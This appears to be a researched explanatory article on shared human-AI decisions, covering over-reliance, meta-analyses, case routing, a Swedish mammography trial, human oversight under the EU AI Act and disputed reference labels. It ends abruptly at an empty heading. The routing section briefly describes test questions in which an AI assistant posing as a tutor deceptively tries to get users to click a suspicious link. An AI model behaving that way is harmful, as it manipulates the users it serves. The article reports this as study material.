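# Shared decisions between people and AI: how they go wrong and how to test them

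## What it means for a person and an AI to share a decision

In a joint decision, a person and an AI system both judge the same case, and their judgments lead to a single answer. A radiologist makes a joint decision when reading a knee scan with an AI's diagnosis on the screen. Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues set up this situation in *Rams, Hounds and White Boxes* (2023) with 12 radiologists from hospitals and health centres across Italy, who worked through 240 MRI exams. For each exam, the radiologist saw the knee in three planes and reported whether it showed a ligament or other abnormality.

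On half of the exams, the radiologist had to give a tentative diagnosis, the *initial judgment*, before seeing any output from the AI. The radiologist then saw the AI's diagnosis, the *advice*, and either kept or changed the first answer to reach a *final decision*. The researchers scored the diagnoses against a *reference standard*, a set of answers treated as correct, which came from MRNet, the collection of knee scans that supplied the exams.

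The AI was simulated and gave the right answer on 80% of the exams, so each radiologist saw about 48 pieces of wrong advice. How the radiologists responded to that advice is much of what one would want to know about the arrangement, but it can be seen only on the exams where their initial judgment was recorded. On the other half, they saw the advice from the start. If a radiologist then got a scan wrong along with the AI, we can't tell from the data whether the advice misled them or they would have missed the tear anyway.

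Lai, Chen and colleagues (2021) explain in *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* that the usual reason for sharing decisions with AI is that people working unaided in fields such as medicine and criminal justice can be slow and inaccurate, while safety, ethics and law are obstacles to full automation. They also found that the subject goes by several names, including human-AI interaction, human-AI collaboration and human-AI teaming.

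### Four ways to divide the work

In the knee study, a person received advice and then made the decision, as in most of the research. In more than 95% of the systems reviewed in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a human made the final decision after receiving input from an algorithm.

A different approach is to route each case to one party or the other. Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues (2024), in *AI, Meet Human*, use the running example of an online forum with far more messages than its moderators can read. Software they call an orchestrator sends each message either to the AI or to a moderator, and whichever receives it decides alone. Strictly speaking, the AI and the moderators share the workload rather than each decision. Moderators never see the AI's advice, so they can't give in to bad advice. The main risk is that the orchestrator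 sends the AI a message that the AI will get wrong.

A person and an AI can also judge every case independently, with a rule fixed in advance to combine their judgments. The rule might be a majority vote among two radiologists and an AI, or an average of their stated probabilities. Nobody has the final say, which prevents people from deferring to the AI at the last moment but also from catching an absurd result. There is some evidence that this general kind of pooling helps. Analytica-world's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports that a team led by the Max Planck Institute for Human Development found that combining human expertise with language models gave the most accurate open-ended diagnoses.

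Finally, a person can supervise an AI that acts. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmed, Anni and Rony, 2026) describes people increasingly overseeing networks of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own. One agent's output becomes the next one's input, so an error can grow on the way. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives an older example, the cruise ship Royal Majesty. Its automated navigation system malfunctioned, the crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground.

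Supervision can look a lot like advice. In what Punzi and colleagues call human overseeing, a moderator sees a message and the machine's label, then accepts or rejects the label. This arrangement could be either advice or supervision. One way to tell them apart is to ask what happens if the person does nothing. With advice, there is no decision until the person makes one, whereas with supervision the AI's action stands. The Royal Majesty's navigation system, for example, could steer the ship aground without the crew's agreement.

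### Better than whom, and wrong in which direction

Vaccaro and colleagues use two standards to judge a human-AI pair. *Augmentation* means that the pair does better than the person alone. *Synergy* means that the pair does better than both the person alone and the AI alone, which is a much harder test.

One experiment shows the difference between augmentation and synergy. It kept the interface, the pool of participants and the accuracy of the AI the same and changed only the task. When the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, people alone got 55% right, the AI alone 73% and the pair 69%. The pair beat people alone by 14 percentage points, which is augmentation, but there was no synergy, and if only accuracy mattered, it would have been better to let the AI answer by itself. When the task was to classify photographs of birds, people alone got 81% right, the AI alone 73% again and the pair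 90%, which is synergy because the pair did better than either alone.

The right test depends on whether the AI could make the decision alone. If the law requires a doctor to sign the diagnosis, it can't, so augmentation is the relevant test. If the AI could decide alone, using a pair without synergy needs some justification other than accuracy. This issue comes up often, because pairs in experiments achieve augmentation on average but not synergy.

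When an AI advises and a person decides, the pair loses accuracy on individual cases in two ways. *Over-reliance* means giving up a right judgment for wrong advice, or accepting wrong advice that one could have caught. For example, a radiologist correctly judges that a ligament is torn, but switches to "normal" after seeing that the AI's answer is "normal". *Under-reliance* means keeping a wrong judgment against right advice. For example, the radiologist judges a torn ligament to be normal and keeps that judgment after seeing that the AI's answer is "torn".

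Terms for reliance vary between papers. In *Rams, Hounds and White Boxes*, Cabitza and colleagues use "over-reliance" for any switch from one's own judgment to the machine's, whether beneficial or detrimental. They call it "detrimental self-reliance" when a person keeps a wrong answer despite correct advice. This is one of eight patterns in their scheme, which covers every combination of right and wrong across the initial judgment, the advice and the final decision.

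Over-reliance and under-reliance describe what happened on a case, but not why. One possible cause of over-reliance is *automation bias*, a tendency to favour a machine's output over contrary evidence. A radiologist shows this bias if they can see the torn fibres on the scan but still write "normal" because that is the AI's output. One possible cause of under-reliance is *algorithm aversion*, a tendency to discount advice because it comes from a machine. Ahmed and colleagues describe people who reject an accurate system after seeing it fail once. For example, a radiologist might see the AI miss an obvious fracture on Monday and dismiss its correct answers for the rest of the week, even though they would have forgiven a colleague for the same mistake.

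The cause of an error can't be inferred from the error alone. Suppose someone is right 60% of the time and has an adviser that is right 90% of the time. If they can't tell which cases the adviser gets wrong, their best policy is to follow it always. They will then sometimes follow wrong advice when they would have been right on their own. Those cases will be recorded as over-reliance, even if no bias caused them.

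### From formulas to language models

People compared human judgment with mechanical rules long before they could consult an AI. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, which collected studies comparing the predictions of clinicians, counselors and others with those of simple statistical formulas. They predicted outcomes such as success in training, return to crime and recovery from psychosis. According to Rufus Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, Meehl counted 16 to 20 studies, depending on how strict one is, and in all but one the formula did about as well as the clinician or better.

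One of those studies included something close to a modern joint decision. Fourteen counselors forecast the first-year grades of 543 college students after interviewing each student for at least 45 minutes. A formula that used only an aptitude test and high-school rank had a smaller average error. When counselors already knew the formula's prediction, their forecasts tended to be less accurate than the formula alone, although the difference was only borderline statistically significant. The weaker counselors predicted as well as the good ones when they had the statistical table to work from. In present terms, that looks like augmentation for the weaker counselors and no synergy.

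Meehl also gave the standard argument for letting a person overrule the formula. Suppose an equation predicts from a professor's habits that he will very probably go to the cinema tonight, but you learn that he has just broken his leg. You would be right to ignore the equation, because it doesn't take broken legs into account.

Recht (2025) argues that statistical rules beat clinical intuition "almost by definition" in the problems Meehl studied, because there are only a few possible outcomes, the data are machine-readable, and the score is an average over many cases. A broken leg is an exception because it is a fact that never made it into the data. Someone who overrides the machine is betting that they have found such a fact, and sometimes they have. The grade study suggests that people also think they have found one when they haven't.

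Meehl was writing about predictions on paper, but by the 1990s machines were flying aircraft and running plants, and researchers' concern had shifted to the people monitoring them. Parasuraman and Riley's 1997 review gave this literature much of its vocabulary. *Misuse* is over-reliance on automation, which can lead to monitoring failures or biased decisions. *Disuse* is neglecting automation that would have helped. Lee and See cite the Royal Majesty as an example of misuse, and paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers as an example of disuse.

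Parasuraman and Riley traced disuse largely to false alarms. Suppose a fault occurs once in 1,000 checks, and a detector always catches it but also goes off on 1% of the healthy checks. In 1,000 checks there will be one true alarm and about ten false ones. An operator who learns to ignore the alarm is responding to how often it is wrong, rather than to a dislike of machines. The designers set the threshold without considering how rare the fault was. Parasuraman and Riley used the term *abuse* for the broader failing of automating a job without due regard for how this affects the performance of the people left in it. Abuse can produce both misuse and disuse, so some apparent operator errors begin with a designer or a manager.

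The AI in these arrangements has since changed a good deal. *A Crossroads for Hybrid Human-Machine decision-making*, by Wilson, Lakshmanan and colleagues, starts with the expert systems of the 1970s, in which the user answered a series of questions until the program produced an opinion. Machine-learning classifiers, which learn from labelled examples to pick one answer from a fixed list, later replaced them. Classifiers supplied most of the evidence about joint decisions up to 2023. About 85% of the results that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled came from tasks with a predefined set of options.

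Wrong advice is harder to record when it comes from a language model than it was with a knee scan and a short list of diagnoses. The advice can be several paragraphs long, with the reasons mixed into the answer. It may be partly right, and the person can argue with it. Even so, the broad pattern of results has held so far. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, looked only at experiments with generative AI and again found augmentation without synergy on average.

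### Over-reliance, subjectivity and bias

Much of what researchers worry about in joint decisions fits under three headings: over-reliance, subjectivity and bias.

Subjectivity concerns the standard used to judge whether a decision is correct. Lai and colleagues list it as one of four ways in which decision tasks differ, along with risk, required expertise, and whether the AI is emulating human judgment or discovering something people don't know. A surgeon may eventually look inside a knee and see whether a ligament is torn. But whether a forum message is hate speech depends on guidelines that, as Punzi and colleagues point out, are vague and change often. If three moderators disagree about a message and one of them gives way to the AI, nobody can tell whether that moderator over-relied on it until someone chooses whose answer counts as correct.

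Bias has two largely unrelated meanings. It can mean a tendency in how a person thinks, such as automation bias, or it can mean decisions that treat some groups of people worse than others. Ahmed and colleagues raise the risk of the second kind when a recruitment system trained on past hiring repeats the discrimination in it. A recruiter who overrules a fair system only when it favours older applicants shows this second kind of bias but not automation bias.

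The three headings are a convenience, and others divide the subject differently. Ahmed and colleagues have six clusters of risk. They put over-reliance under trust miscalibration and give a separate cluster to "capability erosion", the loss of skill through long use of an aid, which does not clearly fit any of the three headings. The headings do not come from *Rams, Hounds and White Boxes* either, where Cabitza and colleagues begin with concerns about automation bias, algorithm aversion and deskilling.

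There is a further trap in citing that work. Federico Cabitza, a computer scientist at the University of Milano-Bicocca, was first author of seven papers in 2023, going by dblp's *Federico Cabitza* page in the computer-science bibliography. Andrea Campagner is second author on all seven, so "Cabitza et al. (2023)" could be any of them and adding another surname doesn't help. The titles do:

- *Rams, Hounds and White Boxes* compares ways of working on knee scans and electrocardiograms (ECGs, recordings of the heart's electrical activity). A "ram" is an AI whose answer comes first, a "hound" one whose answer follows the human's, and a "white box" one that comes with explanations.
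- *AI Shall Have No Dominion* proposes a way to measure an AI system's influence on human judgment, with automation bias as the harmful part and "algorithm appreciation" as the useful part, and applies it to four medical case studies.
- *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing*, with Valerio Basile, is the one closest to subjectivity. It makes the case for keeping the differing judgments of the people who label data.
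- *Painting the Black Box White* reports experiments with explainable AI in the reading of ECGs.
- *Let Me Think!* is about explanations that feed doubts about the AI's advice.
- *Quod erat demonstrandum?* works towards a typology of what "explanation" means in explainable AI.
- *Demo: Decision Support System Quality Assessment Tool* presents a tool for assessing systems that support decisions.

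## Deciding whether to combine them at all

Before building a joint decision process, designers need to find out whether it is worth having. To do this, they should score the person alone, the AI alone and the pair on the same cases, against the same reference standard. If the pair gets easier cases, it will look better than it is.

The score for the AI working alone is often the easiest to get. When a classifier gives the advice, the test records already include its answer to every case, and someone only has to mark the answers. A chatbot's score is harder to get because its answers depend on what the person types. Someone has to choose the prompt it gets when there is no person, and a careless prompt will make the AI look weak.

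To measure how well people do alone, a study must have them work without the AI, or at least commit to an initial judgment before they see its advice. Initial judgments are convenient because the same person supplies the scores with and without the AI. But people who know that advice is coming may try less hard at first, which would make the AI seem more helpful than it is.

Comparing the pair with "the better of the two" can also slightly understate the benefit of combining them. Suppose the person and the AI are equally good, but each scores a little above or below its true level by luck. The luckier one becomes the baseline, so the baseline tends to be too high. This bias shrinks as the number of cases grows, and a tester can avoid it by picking the stronger partner on one set of cases and running the comparison on another.

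### The average over hundreds of experiments

Experiments on joint decisions measure performance in different units, such as percent correct, minutes taken or marks for an essay. To pool the results, researchers use *Hedges' g*, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores, with a correction for small samples. If accuracy on a task typically varies by 10 percentage points from person to person, a g of 0.5 is a difference of 5 points. Below, a positive g means the pair did better.

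The 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues covered 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured the performance of the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. Their October 2026 update draws on almost entirely different studies, but its results are very similar.

| | 2024 meta-analysis | 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of AI | mostly not generative | generative only |
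| Papers | 74 | 420 |
| Pair against the person alone | g = 0.64 (370 effect sizes) | g = 0.53 (1,955 effect sizes) |
| Pair against the better of the two | g = -0.23 (370 effect sizes) | g = -0.35 (171 effect sizes) |

The 2026 figure for synergy rests on less evidence than the other 2026 figure, with fewer than 9% of the effect sizes behind it, because only 54 of the 451 experiments tested the AI alone. Researchers may be more likely to test the AI alone on tasks where they expect it to be strong. If so, -0.35 overstates the loss for the other experiments. Leaving out eight experiments with unusual results reduced the loss to -0.20, which was still clearly below zero.

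The figure of 0.53 has a different weakness. Smaller experiments tended to report larger gains, which could be because small experiments with disappointing results went unpublished. A standard check for missing studies found none, but Vaccaro and colleagues accept that this does not rule them out.

AI agents did nearly all the work on the update. One agent started with the papers already in the collection and looked up every paper they cited and every paper that cited them, which eventually produced 15,495 records. Another agent read the abstracts and kept 2,403. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then read the full papers, accepted 420 and copied out the numbers. The process repeats on a schedule, so the averages will change as new experiments appear.

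The researchers checked the agents' work themselves on 30 papers at each stage. They also had a model from another company, Claude Fable 5.1, recheck 30 at each stage. Its decisions matched the agents' on 90% of abstracts and 83% of full papers, and it found no wrong mean, standard deviation or sample size. This is encouraging, but finding no such errors in 30 papers is still compatible with errors in as many as one paper in ten. And if an agent wrongly rejects an eligible paper at the start, that paper never reaches the later checks.

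The age of the evidence is also a problem. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) warn in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* that the 2024 figures come from experiments run mostly before the strongest language models existed, often with simple classifiers. The update partly addresses this, but it accepts only peer-reviewed papers. Because peer review takes time, much of its evidence must concern models weaker than the one used to read the papers.

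### When the pair gains and when it loses

The averages are a poor guide to any one hospital or office because, in both meta-analyses, more than 90% of the variation in results reflected real differences between experiments rather than sampling noise. Knowing which kinds of experiment had good results is more useful.

In the 2024 data, the benefit of combining a person and an AI depended mainly on which was better alone. When the person was better, the pair outperformed both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, the pair outperformed the person (g = 0.74) but did worse than the AI (g = -0.54).

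Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task may also be better at telling which advice to trust. This would fit the experiment with bird photographs and fake hotel reviews. People were good at recognising birds, so they could often see when the AI was wrong. They were barely better than chance at spotting fake hotel reviews, so they had little to go on when they overruled the AI. This explanation is plausible, but the meta-analysis did not test it.

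The update supports only half of this. Pairs again beat people alone by a wide margin when the AI was the stronger partner, but not when the person was. When the person is the stronger partner, beating the person counts as synergy, so the 2026 data do not repeat the clear gain of 0.46. This was the only situation in which the earlier figures strongly supported combining a person with an AI to improve accuracy. It is also becoming rarer, since the AI alone was significantly better than people at decision tasks in the newer experiments.

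Creative work looked more promising in 2024. On tasks with an open-ended product, such as a text or an image, people and AI together had a g of 0.19 against the better partner working alone, compared with -0.27 on choices from a fixed list. The creative-task figure came from only 34 effect sizes and could be zero. The researchers guess that creative tasks include a lot of routine work that an AI can do while a person supplies the idea.

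That points to giving the person and the AI different parts of a task. Only three of the 106 earlier experiments fixed such a division in advance, and the gain they showed was too uncertain to be strong evidence. In the update by Vaccaro and colleagues, division of labour was associated with both greater augmentation and better results relative to the stronger partner. Explanations from the AI were also associated with greater augmentation, which they had not been in the 2024 analysis.

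These are leads for new experiments rather than design rules. The researchers looked at many features without adjusting for the number of comparisons, and the features overlap. Experiments that divided the work may also have used tasks that are easy to divide. Paid online workers gained less from AI than other participants did, so an experiment on such workers may understate what a professional would gain.

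### Sending each case to whoever is more likely to be right

If people lose accuracy by giving in to the AI, another option is to have the person and the AI answer separately, then choose between their answers case by case. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, using 1,886 questions from nine existing collections. The questions tested specialist knowledge or fact-finding, required reading a long document, or asked whether an AI assistant in a transcript was behaving deceptively.

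Three to five of the more than 420 online participants answered each question, and their majority vote counted as the human answer. The AI, GPT-5-mini, answered every question 20 times, and its most frequent answer counted as its judgment. The participants and the AI also stated how confident they were.

The researchers used 40% of the questions to work out how often answers at each level of confidence were right, and to set the routing rules. One rule was to use the AI's answer unless its confidence fell below a threshold. They dropped one collection of questions because the AI already got 98% of them right. That left 952 questions for the test.

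People alone got 49.9% right, the AI alone 68.9% and the best routing rules 69.3%. The gain over the AI was four questions out of 952. An experiment of this size had only about a 5% chance of detecting such a small effect, so the 0.4-point gain alone is almost no evidence either way.

The gain was small partly because the AI was wrong and the people right on just 8.9% of questions. A perfect router would have picked the human answer on exactly those questions and reached roughly 78% accuracy. The actual rules captured very little of that possible improvement.

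The rules failed because the AI's stated confidence was much the same whether its answers were right or wrong. On the deception questions, its confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. The rules therefore selected the AI's answer almost every time. In one collection of deception questions, an assistant posing as a tutor tried to get users to do things like click a suspicious link. People were slightly better than the AI at recognising this (83.3% against 81.7%). The routed answers still scored 81.7%, because the rules could not identify this as a topic on which to prefer people's answers.

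Routing might work better if it depended on the type of case instead. Xu and colleagues found that people were good at noticing social manipulation, while the AI was better at technical threats. They suggest that a router could use such patterns.

The researchers also tried two kinds of collaboration on the questions where the AI was least confident. In one, people saw the AI's two likeliest answers with a short explanation of each. Their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the AI's 37.7%. People mostly adopted the AI's correct answers rather than catching its mistakes. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points where the AI was right and by 5.3 where it was wrong, and the smaller gain could easily be chance.

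In the other, the AI split each question into smaller ones and passed the uncertain parts to a person. This raised accuracy from 37.5% to 62.5% on a handful of questions about long texts, but the same method scored zero on the deception questions. The AI had divided each conversation by its surface topics, such as gardening advice, and nobody was asked whether the assistant was being deceptive. Dividing the work can help, but whoever divides it has to make sure the parts still address the original question.

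GPT-5-mini is well behind today's models, and the participants were not experts. A stronger AI would miss fewer of these questions, while specialists would get more of the missed ones right than the public did. Nobody can predict the net effect for a particular job. But the share of cases that the AI gets wrong and people get right is easy to count before building anything. That share is the most that routing cases between the two can add to the AI's accuracy.

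### A field success in breast screening

The strongest evidence in favour of combining people and AI comes from Sweden's national breast screening programme. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the full results of MASAI, a trial in 105,934 women. Half had standard screening, in which two radiologists read each set of X-rays. For the other half, an AI helped decide how many radiologists would read the X-rays and where they should look.

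Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe how this worked in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*. The software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, set so that about a tenth of examinations received each score. Examinations with a score of 1 to 9 went to one radiologist, and those with a score of 10 went to two. The radiologists could see the score throughout.

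For scores of 8 to 10, the software could also mark suspicious spots on the images. The radiologist first read the images without these marks, then with them. The AI flagged the riskiest 1%, and the radiologists had instructions to call those women back for more tests unless the alarm was obviously false.

Most of the saving in labour follows from the sorting rule. If nine examinations in ten are read once and the tenth is read twice, ten examinations take 11 readings instead of 20, a cut of 45%. The actual cut among the first 80,000 women was 44.3%.

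Measuring accuracy here takes two figures, because fewer than 1% of the women had cancer and a program that always answered "normal" would be right more than 99% of the time. *Sensitivity* is the share of cancers that screening finds, and *specificity* is the share of healthy women it correctly clears. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, so AI helped find a larger share of the cancers without raising the rate of false alarms.

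The main outcome was the rate of *interval cancers*, which are diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next round. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. That is 12% fewer with AI, but the data were compatible with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial ruled out an increase of more than 20%, as it was designed to do, but did not establish a reduction.

The raw counts are also a reason for some caution about the gain in sensitivity. According to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), screening with AI found 76 more cancers than screening without it (338 against 262), but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers (82 against 93). Chance may explain part of the gap. The rest implies that, without AI, many of the additional cancers would have come to light only after the two-year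 follow-up. Some might never have caused harm, in which case finding them raised sensitivity without helping the patients.

Even with that reservation, the result is impressive. The combination was at least as safe as two radiologists and took a little over half as much reading. But the result can't show synergy, because nobody tested the AI alone.

Another Swedish study, led by Karin Dembrower, tested the AI alone as well as with a radiologist. AuntMinnie, a radiology news site, reported that the team found both on a par with two radiologists. The AI alone detected 246 cancers, two radiologists 250, and one radiologist with the AI 261. Combining them seems to have helped, at least with detection, though the AI alone was not far behind.

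Several features of MASAI may explain why screening went well when so many laboratory pairs did worse than their stronger member. Besides giving advice, the AI divided the labour by directing the radiologists' attention to the examinations that most needed it. The radiologists were also mostly experienced, and they read the images before seeing any marks. The trial introduced the whole procedure at once, so we can't tell how much each part contributed. We also can't assume that it would work as well with other software, other X-ray machines or less experienced readers.

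### Keeping a person for other reasons

If an AI alone finds nearly as many cancers as two radiologists, average accuracy isn't enough to justify keeping a radiologist. Supporters of human involvement usually cite accountability, people's ability to contest a decision, and failures too rare to show up in a test.

Accountability means that someone answers for the decision. A patient can question a doctor, and a medical board can discipline one, but neither can hold software to account in the same way. A hospital or manufacturer can still be liable for a machine's errors, as with a faulty pacemaker, so accountability does not necessarily require a person to review every case.

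People who contest a decision need someone with the power to change it. Someone refused a loan may know a relevant fact that the system didn't use, like the broken leg in Meehl's example. EU data protection law gives people a right to human intervention in certain fully automated decisions. This is another reason to have people available when somebody objects, which takes much less work than having them review every decision.

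Rare failures are a better reason to have a person look at each case. An AI that makes no absurd mistakes in a test of 1,000 cases could still have a true rate as high as three in 1,000. A software update to a scanner might change how the images look and cause a day of wrong answers. A radiologist has a fair chance of noticing if they read the scans independently, but may not if they only glance at the AI's answer and sign. Xu and colleagues' participants didn't help much on the questions the AI got wrong.

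So the argument depends on whether the reviewer really reviews. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, examined 41 policies that prescribe such oversight. He argued that people are mostly unable to do what these policies expect of them, and that the policies make matters worse by letting officials justify a flawed algorithm by pointing to the person who supposedly oversees it. A critic in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* also said that too many people see human oversight as a cure-all.

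When something goes wrong, that person can become what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called a *moral crumple zone* in 2019. A car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator takes the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the reputation of the technology. One of her cases was the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447. The autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to take over after automation had left them with little practice at flying by hand. A radiologist who has 20 seconds to approve each AI diagnosis is in a similar position, formally accountable for errors they have no real chance to catch.

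Green proposed requirements for agencies rather than simply removing people from decisions. Before using an algorithm, an agency should have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that its form of oversight works. The public should then be able to examine the justification and evidence. The Swedish trial comes close to providing this kind of evidence for one screening procedure. Most arrangements with "a human in the loop" have no comparable evidence.

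### What the EU AI Act requires

For some uses, the law will determine whether a person has to be involved. The EU's AI Act became law in 2024, and its "high-risk" category includes many tools for hiring, credit scoring and marking exams, and many AI components of regulated products such as medical devices. *Article 14*, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, requires the makers of these systems to design them so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.

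The people overseeing the system must be able to understand what it can and can't do, monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance, ignore or reverse its output, and stop it. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

Unusually for a law, *Article 14* mentions automation bias by name. The maker must enable overseers to keep in mind that they may come to trust the output too much or without thinking. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) describe this as a duty to enable awareness. This is a modest demand, because a warning on the screen might make a reviewer aware of the bias without making them any better at spotting wrong advice.

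Article 14 also sets no standard for the accuracy of the pair. A company could comply even if the pair did worse than the AI alone, provided the oversight was effective in the law's sense. This is not necessarily a mistake, since protecting rights and maximising average accuracy are different aims. But complying with Article 14 is no substitute for measuring the three scores.

None of this applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which entered into force in July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for uses on the Act's own list, such as hiring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Software that reads mammograms will usually be a medical device, so the later date applies.

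The amendments, which the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out in full, don't change the wording of Article 14. But they allow the European Commission to limit how it and neighbouring articles apply to AI in products whose own safety laws offer equal or greater protection. The Commission has until August 2027 to decide where this applies, so makers of medical AI don't yet know exactly what oversight they will have to provide.

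If a system is already on the market when the rules take effect, they apply to it only once its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. A private employer could therefore go on using a hiring tool from 2026 for years without Article 14 applying to it, as long as the tool's design doesn't change significantly.

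## Settling what counts as a correct decision

Scores for the person, the AI and the pair mean little until someone settles the reference standard, because a different standard can give very different scores. *Every Ground Truth is a Human Construction, not an Objective Truth* (Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff, 2026) describes a model that sorted the surface of Mars into 14 types of terrain and got 74% right. When the researchers merged the types into five broader ones and trained a new model, it got 92% right. Neither figure is the "real" accuracy, and someone choosing a landing site for a rover has to decide which distinctions between types of terrain matter.

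Another of their examples is a popular dataset that labels mushrooms as edible or poisonous. Its makers grouped mushrooms of unknown edibility with the poisonous ones and didn't keep a record of which ones these were. Grouping them this way is sensible for people who eat wild mushrooms, but in a test based on these labels, someone who correctly calls a mushroom edible may be marked wrong.

### Disagreement with and without a fact

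Experts often disagree even about questions that have a true answer, such as whether a ligament is torn. In their 2021 book *Noise*, Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein define noise as unwanted variation between judgments that should agree.

Dlugos, Mazwi and colleagues (2025), in *Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision making*, set out the book's categories. *Level noise* means some people are stricter than others on average. *Stable pattern noise* means people have their own lasting reactions to particular kinds of case. For example, a doctor who once missed a diagnosis in a farmer might send every farmer with chest pain for an angiogram. *Occasion noise* comes from temporary conditions such as tiredness or a clinic running late. In one study they reviewed, surgeons gave opinions on the same 19 test cases at different times, and at least a fifth of the answers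 changed on 12 of them.

Other questions, such as whether a forum comment is offensive, have no fact to settle them. Kahneman and his co-authors would call the answer an evaluative judgment rather than a predictive one. They also apply the word "noise" to some evaluative judgments, such as criminal sentences, because a sentence shouldn't depend on which judge is sitting that day. So disagreement can be unacceptable even when no fact settles the question, and someone has to decide how much of it is unwanted.

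A forum can make that decision through the question it asks. *Perspectivist approaches to natural language processing*, a survey of the field, contrasts *prescriptive* labelling, which discourages people from applying their own views, with *descriptive* labelling, which encourages it. "Does this comment break our rule on slurs?" is a prescriptive question, which a moderator can get wrong by misreading the rule, whereas any honest answer to a descriptive question such as "Do you find this comment offensive?" is correct.

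Trouble starts when people wrongly think they are answering the same question. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) reports on experts who rated an AI's responses about mental health on a five-point scale. In 163 of the 170 cases where one expert rated a response 4 for its handling of boundaries and ethical disclaimers, another rated it 2. The two seem to have had different ideas of good care, since carelessness would not produce such a regular gap. Averaging their ratings to 3 would represent neither expert's view.

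Some disagreement arises because the question is unclear or incomplete. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians on whether chatbots' answers to health questions met set criteria. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases overall, and on 28.0% of those where the question was ambiguous or left out relevant information. Where the medicine itself was uncertain, they disagreed on 13.4%, almost the same as where nothing was uncertain (13.2%).

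Before recruiting more experts, it is worth checking that your current ones have all the information they need. This won't resolve most of the disagreement, because missing information explained only about 3% of the variation in it. Removing the strictest and most lenient graders wouldn't help much either, since differences between physicians accounted for just 2.4% of the variation in their grades.

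### How much agreement is more than luck

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of cases on which two people give the same answer. This can look impressive when one answer is much more common than the other. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two readers each call 20% of scans positive and agree on 85% of scans. If they answered at random at those rates, both would say "positive" on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of scans and both would say "negative" on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%. Chance agreement is therefore 0.68, and kappa is (0.85 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.53. The readers achieved about half of the possible agreement beyond chance.

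The 85% agreement rate made the readers look more consistent than they were, because most of their agreement is on scans that both call normal. Each reader calls 40 of the 200 scans positive, but only 25 scans are in both sets of 40. If each had called half the scans positive, the same 85% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.70.

A high kappa doesn't show that anyone is right. Two radiologists who learned the same mistake from the same teacher will agree very well.

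### What a faulty standard does to the scores

Suppose a question has two possible answers, and the standard is wrong on a share *r* of cases, independently of the judge's own mistakes. A judge with true accuracy *p* matches the standard when both are right or both are wrong, so the measured accuracy is:

p(1 − r) + (1 − p)r

If 10% of the labels are wrong, a judge who is right 90% of the time appears to be right 82% of the time, and one who is right 80% of the time appears to be right 74% of the time. A perfect judge would score 90%. The gap between the first two judges shrinks from ten points to eight. In general, the gap is multiplied by 1 − 2r, where r is the fraction of labels that are wrong. A test therefore needs more cases to detect a real difference between a person and an AI.

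In practice, labels are least reliable on the cases that experts find hard. In *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026) scored three radiologists and several AI models on 500 chest X-rays against the majority vote of five other radiologists. The three radiologists averaged 95% accuracy when the five had been unanimous, but 63% when the vote had been three to two.

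The gap between radiologists and AI was also smaller on contested X-rays. In spotting support devices, the radiologists got 98% right on the unanimous X-rays and Google's Gemini 3 got 72%. On the 50 X-rays with a split vote, the scores were 67% and 62%. Someone who tested only on contested X-rays might conclude that the AI was nearly as good as a radiologist, even though it missed devices that nearly any radiologist would see.

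Rikhye et al. (2024), in *Closing the AI generalization gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences*, found a similar pattern for skin conditions in one of their two data sets. Dermatologists scored 92% and the AI 82% on cases where a panel was unanimous, but the two scored about the same where the panel completely disagreed. In the other data set, the dermatologists did much better than the AI even on the most disputed cases.

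Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting results separately for each level of agreement. This is good advice, as long as nobody then ignores the contested cases. These are probably harder than the unanimous ones, and they are the cases on which a doctor is most likely to want a second opinion.

### Why the errors can favour the AI

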